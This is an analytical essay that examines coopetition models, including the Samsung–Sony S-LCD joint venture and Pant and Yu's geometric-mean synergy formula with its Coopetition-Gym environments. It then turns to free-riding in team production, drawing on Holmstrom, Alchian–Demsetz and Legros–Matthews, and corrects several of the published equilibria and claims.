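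Brooks argues that the other standard examples also fail. Wartime convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* crossed most of the Atlantic without an escort because she was fast enough to be safe alone. Armies in the First World War lost segments of a front without losing all of it. Listeners can enjoy a tight rhythm section despite a poor guitarist.

The last example on the list is the chain bridge. The Silver Bridge over the Ohio River hung from chains of steel bars and fell in 1967 after a single bar broke, so Brooks is wrong to dismiss the example by claiming that nobody built bridges from chain.

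The objection is a good one wherever people can withdraw and provide for themselves, as an owner can by building a ring dike around a field. Collapse harms them less, because they have something to fall back on, and the cooperation gap has to be measured against the best arrangement available, which may not be a shared one. The objection is weaker when a person's part is useless without the others' parts, as a single link is without the rest of the chain.

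## A joint venture between rivals: the Samsung–Sony coopetition model

In 2004 Samsung and Sony set up a joint company, S-LCD, to make large liquid-crystal panels, while still competing for the same television buyers. Samsung had the factories and engineers for the newest panels. Sony had neither at the scale it needed, but it contributed about $2 billion, a commitment to buy panels and a premium brand. Like the islander with a ring dike, each firm could earn something from its own investment even if the other did nothing.

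In a 1996 book, Adam Brandenburger and Barry Nalebuff popularised the word *coopetition* for such relationships, in which partners cooperate to create value and compete over how to divide it. Pant and Yu turned the idea into formulas and used S-LCD as their test case. They later built the formulas into Coopetition-Gym, whose twenty games include one based on the venture.

### What each partner earns

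The total value that the partners create is

V = Σ f(a_i) + γ × (geometric mean of the a_i)

where f(a) = 20 ln(1 + a) and γ = 0.65. The contribution a_i is now the amount that firm i invests. The function f gives the value a firm creates by itself, with diminishing returns: the first unit invested creates about 14 and the twentieth about 1. The second term is the premium. If both firms invest 50, each creates 78.6 by itself and the premium is 32.5, for a total of 189.8. Coopetition-Gym's *Value Creation & Complementarity* describes this premium as a 17 per cent increase, but 32.5 is 17 per cent of the total and 21 per cent more than the firms would create separately.

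Each firm starts with an endowment e_i, keeps whatever it doesn't invest, keeps all of its individual value and receives a share α_i of the premium. Its private payoff is

π_i = e_i − a_i + f(a_i) + α_i × γ × (geometric mean)

The shares add up to 1, and the firms agree on them before they invest. For S-LCD, Pant and Yu set Samsung's share at 0.55 and Sony's at 0.45, based on their judgement of the firms' bargaining power and on the company's ownership, since Samsung held half the stock plus one share.

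The last part of the model is a weight, D, which measures how much one firm depends on the other. Firm i maximises π_i + D_ij × π_j, so a firm with a D of 0 considers only its own payoff, and one with a D of 1 values both payoffs equally. To calculate D, an analyst rates the importance of each of the firm's goals, multiplies each rating by how hard the partner would be to replace for that goal, and adds the results. Sony's manufacturing capacity goal had an importance of 0.5, and Samsung scored 1 because it was the only source. Production expertise had an importance of 0.4, and Samsung scored 0.9. The remaining 0.1 didn't depend on Samsung, so Sony's D is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.86. Samsung depended on Sony for capital, guaranteed sales and brand association, and its D is 0.64.

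Besides wanting a premium that vanishes with a zero and rewards balance, the platform's designers give some practical reasons for choosing the geometric mean. It treats the partners symmetrically, it scales with the size of their contributions, and it is smooth, which makes the best choice easier to calculate. The arithmetic mean has all three of these properties too, so they are no reason to prefer the geometric mean to additive synergy, and the minimum lacks only the smoothness. (In a separate model of teams, the same authors add efforts together instead.)

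### Who is owed the premium?

Brandenburger and Nalebuff define a partner's *added value* as the total value with everyone taking part minus the total without that partner. This naturally caps what a partner can demand, because the others would be better off without a partner who took more.

Suppose again that both firms invest 50, and that an absent partner counts as a contribution of zero. Without Sony, the premium disappears and only Samsung's individual value of 78.6 remains. Sony's added value is therefore 111.1, its own 78.6 plus the whole premium of 32.5, and Samsung's is the same. The two added values sum to 222.3, but the total value is only 189.8. The firms can't both receive the whole premium, even though it depends on each of them.

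The shortfall grows with the number of partners: with N partners, the added values exceed the total by N − 1 times the premium. Five partners who each invest 50 still produce a premium of 32.5, since the geometric mean doesn't grow with the number of partners, but their added values exceed the total by 130. With the arithmetic mean there is no shortfall. Sony's departure would remove only half of the premium, so each firm's added value would be 94.9, and these would sum to exactly the total.

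This calculation depends on keeping the absent partner in the formula. If one of the five leaves and the geometric mean is taken over the other four, the mean is still 50 and the premium doesn't change. A group could therefore restore the premium lost to a partner who contributes nothing just by removing that partner from the formula. Whether this would work in reality depends on whether the missing contribution was necessary, which can't be determined from the formula. The question hardly arises with two firms, because a venture with one member has no joint premium.

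Added value doesn't determine how the firms divide the premium, so the shares α_i are a separate assumption in the model. Pant and Yu suggest starting from the Shapley value, which averages what a partner adds over every order in which the partners could join. With two firms, the first to join adds none of the premium and the second adds all of it, so the Shapley value gives each firm half, however unequal their dependence. The split of 0.55 to 0.45 reflects judgements about bargaining that aren't part of the formula for V.

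### Solving the venture

Take two partners with equal shares and an endowment of 100 each, and let D be 0. Another unit of investment costs a partner 1. It brings in 20/(1 + a) of individual value. When contributions are equal, it also raises the geometric mean by half a unit and the premium by 0.325, of which the partner receives 0.1625. The partner therefore stops when

20/(1 + a) + 0.1625 = 1

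which gives a = 22.9. There is no other equilibrium. If contributions were unequal, the larger contributor would get less than 0.1625 from another unit and would want to stop below 22.9, while the smaller contributor would want to go above it, so the larger contribution would have to be the smaller one.

At the joint optimum, the partners count the whole increase in the premium, so 0.325 takes the place of 0.1625 and each invests 28.6.

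| Situation | Investments | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 22.9 and 22.9 | 148.0 each |
| Joint optimum | 28.6 and 28.6 | 148.5 each |
| One shirks while the other keeps to the optimum | 23.4 and 28.6 | 148.9 and 147.6 |
| One quits, the other doesn't react | 0 and 22.9 | 100 and 140.6 |
| One quits, the other adjusts | 0 and 19 | 100 and 140.9 |
| Both invest everything | 100 and 100 | 124.8 each |

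The cooperation gap is 0.43, or 0.3 per cent of what each partner earns, compared with 32 out of a possible 50 in the five-owner dike. Free-riding does so little harm here because most of a firm's return comes from its own individual value, which it already takes fully into account. A partner who shirks on an agreement to invest 28.6 gains less than half a unit and lowers the other's earnings by about 0.9.

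A firm that quits destroys the entire premium, as Pant and Yu maintain. The remaining partner loses 7.4, or 7.1 after cutting its investment to 19. But the quitter loses 48, of which about 7.4 is its share of the premium and the rest is profit it would have made on its own investment. No selfish firm would quit, whatever its partner did.

Part of that 48 comes from a simplification. Each firm chooses a single level of investment, which produces both its individual value and its part of the premium, so a firm can't leave the venture and go on investing by itself. If it could, it would invest 19 and earn 140.9, and staying would be better by only 7.1. That comparison is more realistic for Sony, which sold its stake in 2012 and went on making televisions.

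Individual value also removes the collapse equilibrium, in which both firms contribute zero, because a firm whose partner contributes nothing still does best by investing 19. This result assumes that a firm's individual value is separate from the premium and that the firm captures all of that value. Pant and Yu list this assumption among the model's limitations and consider it more realistic for a panel factory than for open-source software. It is somewhat doubtful even for the factory if neither firm would have built one on that scale alone.

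### The same venture under other rules

Keeping everything else the same, the premium can be proportional to any of the other combining rules.

| Premium | Equilibrium investment | Equilibrium payoff | Optimal investment | Optimal payoff | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ × geometric mean | 22.9 | 148.02 | 28.6 | 148.45 | 0.43 |
| γ × arithmetic mean | 22.9 | 148.02 | 28.6 | 148.45 | 0.43 |
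| γ × minimum | 19.0 to 28.6 | 147.09 to 148.45 | 28.6 | 148.45 | 0 to 1.36 |
| γ × sum | 28.6 | 157.75 | 56.1 | 161.26 | 3.51 |

As in the dike example, the two means differ only when contributions are unequal. If one partner quits and the other keeps contributing 22.9, the remaining partner loses 3.7 under the arithmetic mean and 7.4 under the geometric mean. The quitter still gets 103.7 under the arithmetic mean, because it receives half of a premium it did nothing to produce.

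The platform's documentation lists "discourages free-riding" as a consequence of the reward for balance. The effect is tiny here. A partner who faces an investment of 28.6 contributes 23.4 under the geometric mean and 22.9 under the arithmetic mean.

The minimum again gives a range of equilibria, but this one runs from 19 to 28.6 instead of starting at 0. Below 19, a firm would invest more for its individual value alone. Above 28.6, it would save more by cutting back than it would lose from its share of the premium.

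The sum produces a gap eight times as large as either mean does, but this is again due to scale. With two partners, the sum doubles the premium at equal contributions, which also raises equilibrium investment and payoffs.

### What the documented games add

This solution applies to the formula that Pant and Yu published. The software's documentation describes several payoffs that differ from that formula, and the differences affect some of the claims about the model. A few may only reflect changes between versions, because Coopetition-Gym's *API Reference* (2026) covers version 0.3.0, from January, while the platform report of May covers version 1. In that report, Pant and Yu give the geometric-mean formula as the default and allow for an extra term in games that involve trust.

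#### A larger premium

In Coopetition-Gym's *TrustDilemma-v0*, a game for two identical agents, the premium is the geometric mean multiplied by 1 + 0.7 × C, where C is the smaller of the two contributions as a fraction of the endowment. The game omits the published formula's 0.65 multiplier, so the premium at full contribution is 170 instead of 65. The game also multiplies the payoffs by a factor that increases with the trust between the agents.

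With trust held constant and D at 0, any common contribution from about 27.5 to 34 is an equilibrium under these equations. The range exists because C introduces a minimum, which creates the same kind of kink as in the dike example. Joint payoffs keep rising up to full contribution. Before the trust factor is applied, each agent gets 177 there, compared with 156 to 158 in equilibrium. The page gives an equilibrium of about 35 and an optimum of 100, which roughly fits its own formula, but this game is very different from the one with an optimum of 28.6.

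Coopetition-Gym's *SLCD-v0*, the game based on the Samsung–Sony venture, uses another value function: 20 times the logarithm of the sum of the two contributions, multiplied by a bonus for complementarity. Much of the value remains when one firm contributes nothing, because the other firm's contribution still counts in the sum.

#### Trust

Trust is a number between 0 and 1 that changes from round to round. In the Samsung–Sony game it starts at 0.65, and a contribution below 30 counts as defection. According to Coopetition-Gym's *Trust Dynamics*, each firm compares its partner's contribution with a baseline of this kind and passes the difference through tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. Trust rises slowly when the resulting signal is positive and falls quickly when it is negative.

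With the usual sensitivity of 1, the signal levels off quickly. A contribution of 28, two units below the baseline, gives −0.96, and a contribution of 0 gives −1. The two therefore damage trust almost equally, although under the geometric mean the first reduces synergy only slightly and the second eliminates it. Two firms that both played the static equilibrium of 22.9 would treat each other as defectors. At the documented rates for the Samsung–Sony game, average trust would fall below 0.05 within six rounds, at which point the game ends.

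The documentation of trust also describes a term added to each firm's utility:

0.2 × trust × (partner's contribution − baseline) × own contribution

This term can be much larger than the geometric-mean premium. If both firms contribute 50, the baseline is 30 and trust is 0.65, each firm gets 130 from the term and about 16 as its share of the premium. When its partner contributes more than about 38, a firm gets back more than 1 from the term alone for every unit it invests, so its best reply is to invest everything.

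Adding the term to the published payoff, with trust fixed at 0.65 and D at 0, creates three equilibria, in which each firm contributes about 3.7, about 32, or 100. The middle one is unstable because a small increase or decrease by one firm leads the other to make a larger change in the same direction. The payoffs are about 116 at the lowest equilibrium and 1,035 at the highest. The lowest equilibrium is a near-collapse like the one that individual value had ruled out. The geometric mean doesn't cause it, since the same three equilibria appear with the arithmetic mean. They exist because each firm's return on its own investment now depends so strongly on how much the other invests.

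### Three claims about the formula

In their report on the platform, Pant and Yu write that γ = 0.65 is high enough that full cooperation "Pareto-dominates the Nash equilibrium by a wide margin", meaning that it leaves everyone much better off. This is wrong for the published payoff. If full cooperation means investing the whole endowment, each partner gets 124.8, compared with 148.0 at the equilibrium. If it means the joint optimum, everyone is better off than at the equilibrium, but only by 0.43. Even at γ = 1, the maximum that the software accepts, full investment gives each partner less than the equilibrium does (142.3 compared with 152.8). Investing everything becomes the joint optimum only when γ reaches about 1.6.

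The margin shrinks further with more partners. Five partners with equal shares invest 19.5 each in equilibrium, barely more than they would alone, and investing the optimal 22 would raise each payoff by only 0.12. The premium is an average, so it doesn't grow with the group, but five partners have to share it.

The claim would be reasonable for the payoff documented for *TrustDilemma-v0*, where full investment is the joint optimum and beats the equilibrium by at least 12 per cent. The claim may have been meant for a game of that kind, but the report applies it to the formula with the smaller premium.

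The report also says that both of its functions for individual value have an infinite slope at zero. This is true of the power function, a^0.75, but the slope of 20 ln(1 + a) is 20/(1 + a), which is 20 at zero, as the platform's guide to the value functions states. The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion that firms invest something, because 20 is far above the cost of 1. It would matter for an activity with a scale factor below 1, because the logarithm alone would then give a firm no reason to start investing, whereas the power function always would.

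The equilibrium lies between zero and full contribution because individual value has diminishing returns. The third claim, which Pant and Yu make in the caption to a graph of the premium, attributes this instead to the concavity of the geometric mean, meaning that each further unit from one agent adds less than the one before. But the arithmetic mean produces exactly the same equilibrium, even though every unit adds the same amount.

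Removing individual value confirms this. The venture then behaves like the dike patrol, where every hour was an equal sacrifice. Equal partners end up contributing nothing if γ is below 4 and everything they have if it is above 4. Under the geometric mean, returns diminish when only one partner invests more, but not when both invest more together.

### What dependence does to the equilibrium

So far each firm has cared only about its own payoff. With the S-LCD weights and shares, Samsung gives Sony's payoff a weight of 0.64, so it counts 0.55 + 0.64 × 0.45 = 0.84 of the premium. Sony gives Samsung's payoff a weight of 0.86 and counts 0.45 + 0.86 × 0.55 = 0.92. Equilibrium investments rise to 26.6 for Samsung and 27.4 for Sony, close to the optimum of 28.6, and more than nine-tenths of the cooperation gap disappears. The difference in bargaining shares has little effect by itself. With D at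 0, Samsung invests 23.3 and Sony invests 22.5.

The platform can train agents on a firm's private payoff, on the version of that payoff with D, or on the average payoff of all the partners. In the static game with equal shares, the private payoff gives 22.9, the average payoff gives 28.6, and the S-LCD weights fall in between. Payoffs at these values differ by less than half a unit, so any large difference between agents trained in these three ways would have to come from something else in the game, such as trust.

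It is not clear that dependence should enter the formula this way. Pant and Yu argue that a firm which depends on its partner has a practical, not altruistic, reason to want the partner to succeed. But Sony depended on Samsung's supply of panels, not on its total profit, part of which came from beating Sony in television sales. A firm that needs a supplier has reason to keep it in business, but also to bargain hard with it or look for another. The model treats strong dependence as goodwill, so the choice of shares has to capture any hard bargaining or search for another supplier.

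Pant and Yu use the model to ask what would have happened if Sony had found a second supplier. They lower Sony's D from 0.86 to 0.61 and raise its share from 0.45 to 0.51, since its bargaining position would have been stronger. They report that Sony's investment would have risen from 22.9 to 25.3 and Samsung's would have fallen from 22.9 to 21.4. Their equations don't give this result. The starting value of 22.9 is the equilibrium with equal shares and no dependence. If the calculation starts from the S-LCD weights, Sony's investment falls from 27.4 to about 26, because its larger share of the premium doesn't make up for its weaker interest in Samsung's share. Samsung's investment also falls slightly.

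### The test against history

Pant and Yu tested the model by scoring it out of 60 against their own list of criteria, which include a plausible level of investment and a plausible increase in it when the firms cooperate. The version with the logarithm scored 58 and the version with the power function 46. They attribute the difference mainly to the increase in investment, which is 41 per cent with the logarithm and 166 per cent with the power function. They took 15 to 50 per cent as the realistic range, based on industry analyses of how joint ventures expand production.

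The 41 per cent is the increase from 19.0 to 26.87, both of which come from the model. A firm invests 19.0 when there is no premium and no dependence. Adding the premium raises this to 22.9, an increase of 20 per cent, and the dependence weights account for the rest. The 41 per cent therefore compares a venture with no venture, whereas the historical range describes how production grew after ventures had started. A match between the two is weak evidence, particularly because the range is wide, at 15 to 50 per cent.

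The test also provides little evidence about the logarithm itself. Let k be what a firm counts as its return, through the premium, on one more unit of investment. The logarithm then raises investment by a factor of roughly 1/(1 − k), while the power function with exponent 0.75 raises it by the fourth power of that factor. This exponent accounts for nearly all of the difference between 41 and 166 per cent. A power function with exponent 0.3 and the same premium would give an increase of about 42 per cent, which is within the range. Keeping the exponent at 0.75 and lowering γ to about 0.2 would also bring the increase within the range.

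The scale factor of 20 in the logarithm has almost no effect on the percentage increase, which stays between 41 and 49 per cent for all the values Pant and Yu tried, from 5 to 25. The scale factor does determine the level of investment. Without one, the power function predicts that a firm with an endowment of 100 will invest only 0.32 of a unit. The logarithm's starting level of 19.0 is far more plausible, though it too is just below the range of 20 to 60 that Pant and Yu list.

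Another of their criteria for the premium is their estimate that the venture created 30 to 40 per cent more value than the firms could have created separately with similar investments. They write that γ = 0.65 is consistent with this estimate, but at the investments the model predicts, the premium is only about 13 per cent of the firms' individual values. It reaches 30 per cent only when both firms invest more than 80.

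The paper reports more than 22,000 simulated trials, a p-value below 0.001 and an effect size of 9.87. Many of these trials repeat the scoring after small random changes to the parameters, and they show that the logarithm's higher score doesn't depend on exact parameter values. But the evidence about real joint ventures is still a single historical case, which the authors also used to choose the parameters, and more trials can't add to it. One robustness check varied the endowment from 10 to 200 and found that the percentage increase stayed the same. This check could hardly have failed, because the endowment is a constant in the payoff and can't affect a firm's choice unless the firm wants to invest all of it.

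The logarithm scores 45 out of 60 in the paper's abstract, 58 in its main text, and both 58 and 59 in the platform report. The page for the Samsung–Sony game also reports 58 out of 60, but apparently for a different test, with 16 points for investment levels, 20 for signs of trust, 16 for market outcomes and 8 for the timing of Sony's exit. The static model can't predict when a partner will leave because it doesn't include time, so the page's score must come from a version in which trust changes.

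The parameters vary as well. Coopetition-Gym's *Environment Classes* uses the same dependence weights and shares as the paper, but its *Parameter Reference* uses weights of 0.45 and 0.40 and equal shares, which would lower the equilibrium from about 27 to 25. The *Parameter Reference* also warns that γ below 0.3 leads to "defection dominance". That does not happen with the published payoff, under which firms invest 19 even if γ is 0.

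#### Learning agents

The documentation also reports how much simulated agents contributed at three values of γ in a set of 760 experiments. The middle column below shows the equilibrium of the static game with two equal partners and D = 0, and the next column shows the joint optimum.

| γ | Static equilibrium, % of endowment | Joint optimum, % of endowment | Average contribution in the experiments, % |
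|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 21.9 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| 0.65 | 22.9 | 28.6 | 52.1 |
| 0.80 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 61.4 |

Contributions rise with γ, as the theory predicts, but about nine times as fast as in the static equilibrium. They are also well above the level that would be best for the partners if the published payoff were all that mattered. Something other than the geometric-mean premium must account for most of the difference. Trust is an obvious candidate, since it rose from 41.8 to 67.2 per cent over the same three values of γ. The figures can't be used to separate the two effects, because they are averages over many games and 20 algorithms, some of which follow fixed rules without learning.

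A comparison in the trust documentation suggests that trust can have a large effect on earnings. A fixed policy of moderate contribution earned 72,494 on average and ended with trust at 99 per cent, while a policy of contributing at random earned 24,939 and ended with trust at 7 per cent. In the static game, two partners who always invest 50 get 144.9 each, only 5 per cent more than the average of 137.7 for two who choose at random between 0 and 100.

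None of these experiments compares the geometric mean with additive synergy. The software implements neither the arithmetic mean nor the minimum, and the experiments change only the size of the premium. A direct test would replace the geometric mean with the arithmetic mean at the same γ. Two identical, selfish partners should then contribute the same as before. A difference should appear only if one partner quits, falls far behind, or contributes erratically.

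## An equal-share team: summed effort and free-riding

Pant and Yu's January 2026 model of work inside a team adds up the members' efforts instead of using the geometric mean. Its main example is a six-person software team at a start-up that makes an app for booking medical appointments. The team has two weeks to connect the app to hospitals' patient records. The client will see whether the connection works, but nobody can easily tell whether the architect planned for unusual cases or whether colleagues really read the code they approved.

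The contribution a_i is now member i's effort, which has an upper limit, and A is the total effort of all N members. The team's output is

Q = ω × A^β

where ω measures productivity and β, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. The members split the output equally and each pays c per unit of her own effort, so her payoff is Q/N − c·a_i. Unlike the firms in the joint venture, she produces nothing on the side.

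### Solving the team

One more unit of effort from any member raises output by ωβA^(β−1). The member who gives it receives 1/N of that and pays c, so she stops when the two are equal. This happens when total effort is

A = (ωβ/(Nc))^(1/(1−β))

If the members split the work equally, each contributes A/N. At the joint optimum, they count the whole increase in output instead of one share of it. Without an upper limit on effort, the optimal total would be N^(1/(1−β)) times as large.

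Pant and Yu derive the right condition for total effort but then do not divide by N, so their formula assigns the whole team's effort to each member. Their expressions for optimal and equilibrium effort simplify to the same formula, although they conclude that optimal effort is larger.

The printed numbers are further off. For the software team, with ω = 30, β = 0.7, c = 1 and N = 6, Pant and Yu evaluate total effort, 3.5^3.33, as 0.62. It is about 65, or nearly 11 units each, which is more than their limit of 10. Even if the other five members all work at the limit, their 50 units fall about 15 short of that total, so a selfish member gives 10 whatever her colleagues do. Everyone giving 10 is also the best joint outcome, so the team meant to illustrate free-riding has none, and its cooperation gap is zero. Pant and Yu put the loss at 68 per cent of the team's potential value. Without the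 limit on effort, it would be about 95 per cent.

The same slip appears in the report on Coopetition-Gym, where Pant and Yu use a team of four with ω = 25 and each member's effort capped at 50. They give an equilibrium effort of 3.53 and call it "an order of magnitude below" the social optimum. The correct equilibrium effort is about 34. At 3.53, a member who gave another unit of effort would gain about 2 for an effort cost of 1, so she would give more. The best joint outcome is for everyone to give 50. Each member then gets 205, compared with 161 at the equilibrium, so free-riding reduces the team's payoff by about a fifth.

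Free-riding can still be severe in this model, but how severe depends heavily on team size. The table varies only team size and keeps the other numbers from the four-member example.

| Members | Equilibrium effort each | Total effort | Equilibrium payoff | Best payoff | Cooperation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 150 | 228 | 228 | 0 |
| 4 | 34.2 | 137 | 161 | 205 | 44 |
| 5 | 13.0 | 65 | 80 | 189 | 109 |
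| 6 | 5.9 | 35 | 45 | 176 | 131 |

Each new member reduces everyone's share, and total effort falls. A team of six produces little more than a third as much as a team of three. "An order of magnitude" would have been roughly right for a team of six.

### When a member quits

The equilibrium condition fixes the team's total effort but not who supplies it. Any division of 137 units among the four members is an equilibrium, provided nobody exceeds 50. If all four contribute equally and one stops working, output falls by 18 per cent before the others react. The other three still want a total of 137, so each raises her effort from 34.2 to 45.7 and output returns to its old level. The member who stopped now gets 196 and the others 150. She has no reason to start again, because another unit of effort would bring her exactly what it cost.

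A second quitter does reduce output. The two remaining members would like to give 68 each but can give at most 50, so output falls to 20 per cent below its original level.

Full replacement also requires a constant cost per unit of effort. If the cost of each further unit rises in proportion to effort, and the equilibrium is again 34.2, the other three increase their effort by only 7 per cent when one quits. Output then falls by 14 per cent, compared with 18 per cent if they had kept their effort unchanged.

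The geometric mean reverses these reactions. This matters for the software because the platform report describes its team environment both ways. Its mathematics section uses summed effort, but its description of *TeamProduction-v0* has the four agents produce output through the geometric mean. If A is N times the geometric mean instead of the sum, equal efforts produce the same output as before. The positive equilibrium is still 34.2 each, but there is now also a collapse equilibrium, as in the dike.

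| What one member does | Others' response | Output under the sum | Output under the geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves her effort | None | −9% | −11% |
| Halves her effort | Best reply | Unchanged; they give 39.9 each | −23%; they give 26.5 each |
| Quits | None | −18% | −100% |
| Quits | Best reply | Unchanged; they give 45.7 each | −100%; they give nothing |

Before anyone reacts, a member who halves her effort does almost the same damage under both rules. Under the sum, her colleagues then work more. Under the geometric mean they cut back, which roughly doubles the loss. Economists call efforts *strategic substitutes* when more from one person leads the others to give less, and *strategic complements* when it leads them to give more.

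Which of these applies depends on β as well as on the combining rule. If the team combines efforts with a CES function and then raises the result to the power β, a colleague's extra effort raises the return on one's own when ρ is below β and lowers it when ρ is above β. When ρ equals β, output is the sum of a separate term for each member, so nobody has a reason to react to anyone else. With β = 0.7, the geometric mean (ρ = 0) makes efforts complements and the sum (ρ = 1) makes them substitutes. In the dike, benefits were proportional to protection (β = 1), so owners ignored their neighbours under the arithmetic mean, whereas members of this team make up for a colleague's absence when efforts are summed.

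The reactions also affect how tempting it is to break an agreement. If all four have agreed to give 50 and three keep their word, those three supply 150 units, more than the 137 that a selfish member wants in total. Under the sum, the fourth member therefore does best by giving nothing. She gains only 3.5, while each of the others loses 46.5. Under the geometric mean she would give 43.6 and gain less than half a unit, and each of the others would lose about 6. Self-interest can therefore lead a member to give nothing under the sum, where one quitter does limited harm, but under the geometric mean it only leads her to give less than she agreed to, as in the dike example.

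### Loyalty

Pant and Yu introduce loyalty to explain why real teams often do better than self-interest predicts. Each member has a loyalty θ between 0 and 1, and they add this term to her payoff:

θ × (0.8 × teammates' payoff + 0.3 × cost of her own effort)

The first part makes her care about her teammates' earnings, and the second makes her own effort feel less burdensome. The January paper uses the teammates' combined payoff. The platform report uses their average, which weakens the effect. In the team of four, a common loyalty of 0.04 is enough to bring everyone up to 50 under the combined version, compared with 0.11 under the average. In a team of six, the corresponding figures are 0.20 and 0.66.

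So with the correct equilibrium, a team of four needs very little loyalty for full effort to be each agent's best choice. In the platform's version, an agent's loyalty is its own recent contribution as a fraction of the maximum. Agents that started at the selfish equilibrium of 34.2 would already have a loyalty of 0.68, far more than they need.

When effort is summed, each member wants the team to reach a particular total, and more loyal members want a larger one. If members differ in loyalty, no two are satisfied with the same total, so at most one chooses an effort between zero and the limit. The most loyal members work at the limit, and the least loyal do nothing. For a team of five AI agents with loyalties from 0.70 to 0.86, Pant and Yu report efforts from 5.03 to 7.94, with no two the same. These efforts can't be an equilibrium of the model.

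The January paper tests the model on the volunteers who built the Apache web server, over four periods from 1995 to 2023. The model predicts average efforts of 50.0, 35.9, 14.5 and 11.5, and the paper scores this result 60 out of 60. The later report gives the corresponding environment 52. But the inputs almost guarantee a decline, because loyalty falls from 0.82 to 0.45 and the group grows from 8 people to about 50, and both changes reduce effort in this model. The reported correlation of 0.983 is between the four predictions and an expected ranking from 4 down to 1. The first prediction is also five times the paper's maximum effort for the project.

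### Is it a team at all?

The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the classic account of this problem in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972). They defined team production as work whose output is not a sum of each person's separate product. If two workers lift a heavy crate into a lorry together, no one can say how much each lifted. People still work this way when they can produce more together than separately. Alchian and Demsetz's solution to shirking was a monitor who keeps whatever is left after paying the others, and so has a reason to watch them carefully.

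Pant and Yu build on this account, but their production function fits only part of it. Output isn't separable, because the value of one member's effort depends on how much the others give, but that value falls as the others give more. Four members who give 34.2 units each produce 783 together. If each worked alone with the same production function, each would produce 297, for a total of 1,186. The group premium is therefore negative, and the members would do better to split up. The platform report describes team output as rising "super-linearly" with total contribution, but that would require β to be above 1, and it is 0.7.

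Under the summed-effort formula, one person who supplied 137 units would produce exactly as much as four people who supplied 137 between them. In a real software team, it is plausible that no single member could build the whole hospital connection. If the architect, the programmers and the tester each do something the others can't, one of the complementary rules describes their work better than a sum does.

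### Why sharing the output isn't enough

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that no rule for dividing output can make efficient effort an equilibrium if the team always shares out exactly what it produces. This covers equal shares as well as rules with a bonus for reaching a target or a fine for missing it. The result applies when output is a smooth, increasing function of effort and members can observe only total output.

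Suppose there is no upper limit on effort and four members are at the joint optimum. The last unit of effort from any of them adds 1 to output and costs her 1. A member who withholds it saves 1, so the rule has to cut her pay by at least 1 to deter her. Nobody knows who withheld it, so the rule has to cut all four members' pay by at least 1 each, or 4 in total. But output has fallen by only 1 and the team must pay out everything that is left, so the cuts can total only 1. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmstrom's article, completes the proof for rules with jumps and kinks, so a sudden penalty doesn't solve the problem either.

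Holmstrom proved that efficient effort isn't an equilibrium, but not how far short of it the team falls. Pant and Yu overstate this result when they describe it as "universal shirking", with everyone giving the minimum. In their own model, equilibrium effort is above zero for every team size.

An upper limit on effort can remove the problem, as it did for the team of three. With three members at 50 units each, the last unit from any one of them adds 3.9 to output and costs 1. A member who bears at least 26 per cent of any fall in output therefore has no reason to hold back, and all three can bear that much because the shares they need total only 77 per cent. With four members, the last unit adds only 3.6, so each needs to bear 28 per cent. Those shares total 112 per cent, slightly more than the 100 per cent available.

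#### Bringing in an outsider

The argument fails if the team can pay out less than it produces. Holmstrom concludes that an outside owner therefore has a useful role, and that firms which partly separate ownership from labour have an advantage over partnerships. Border gives a simple scheme. Suppose each of the four members receives 250 if output reaches 1,020, which requires 50 units from everyone, and nothing otherwise. The owner keeps the remaining 20. A member who gives 49 units instead of 50 saves 1 but loses the payment of 250.

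The scheme makes full effort an equilibrium, but it also turns summed effort into a weakest-link problem. Three members can't reach the target without the fourth, so if one quits, everyone loses the whole payment. Zero effort by everyone also becomes an equilibrium, unless the owner designs the rewards to rule it out. This collapse comes entirely from the pay scheme, since the production function hasn't changed.

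Members who dislike risk may not need an outsider. *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one randomly chosen member when output is too low. That member collects what the others forfeit, so the team still pays out exactly what it produces. Risk-averse members work to avoid this lottery even though their average pay is the same. Rasmusen finds that the contract achieves efficient effort in more cases than any other budget-balancing contract.

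#### The minimum escapes, the geometric mean doesn't

Some production functions can also let a team overcome free-riding. *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships* (Legros and Matthews, 1993) shows exactly when a partnership can be fully efficient. Full efficiency is possible under the minimum rule, which economists call Leontief technology.

Everyone in the same team of four gives 50 units, and then one member drops to 49. The table shows how much she would lose and save if output depended on the sum, on four times the geometric mean, or on four times the minimum.

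| Combining rule | Fall in output | Her share of the fall | Effort saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 3.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Minimum | 14.3 | 3.6 | 1 |

When output depends on the minimum effort, her lapse also wastes a unit from each of her colleagues. Output falls by four times the value of her own unit, so her quarter share of the loss equals that unit's full value. Equal shares are therefore enough to deter her, and the team doesn't need an outsider. If members' costs differ, each needs a share in proportion to her cost of one more unit at the optimum, and these shares add up to 100 per cent.

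Holmstrom's free-riding argument applies to the geometric mean as well as the sum because the geometric mean, like every CES rule with a finite ρ, is smooth wherever all contributions are positive. The argument depends only on small reductions from efficient effort, so it holds even though output would be zero if anyone contributed nothing.

This changes if members can choose only 0 or 50. Under the sum, one member choosing 0 then reduces output by 186. Each member saves 50 by quitting, so deterring all four requires pay cuts totaling 200, and the team again falls just short. Under the geometric mean, the same lapse reduces output from 1,020 to zero, so equal shares are more than enough to deter it. Legros and Matthews find that efficiency is possible for almost all partnerships with a finite number of possible actions. When members differ, output usually depends on who lapsed, so the team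 can identify someone who wasn't responsible and pay that person the fines. In the example under the sum, all four members are interchangeable, so the team can't use output to rule anyone out.

Partnerships with smooth production can still come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally shirks on purpose. Suppose output is the sum of two partners' efforts, and each partner's cost is half the square of her effort. The best outcome is for each to give 1 unit, which leaves a surplus of 1. Let the first partner give 1 unit 99 per cent of the time and nothing the other 1 per cent. Output can then fall below 1 only if the second partner gives less than her full unit, so when it does, she pays the first a fine. When output is 1 or more, the first partner receives just enough to cover her cost, whatever effort she chose, and the second gets the rest. The first partner is therefore willing to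 choose her effort at random.

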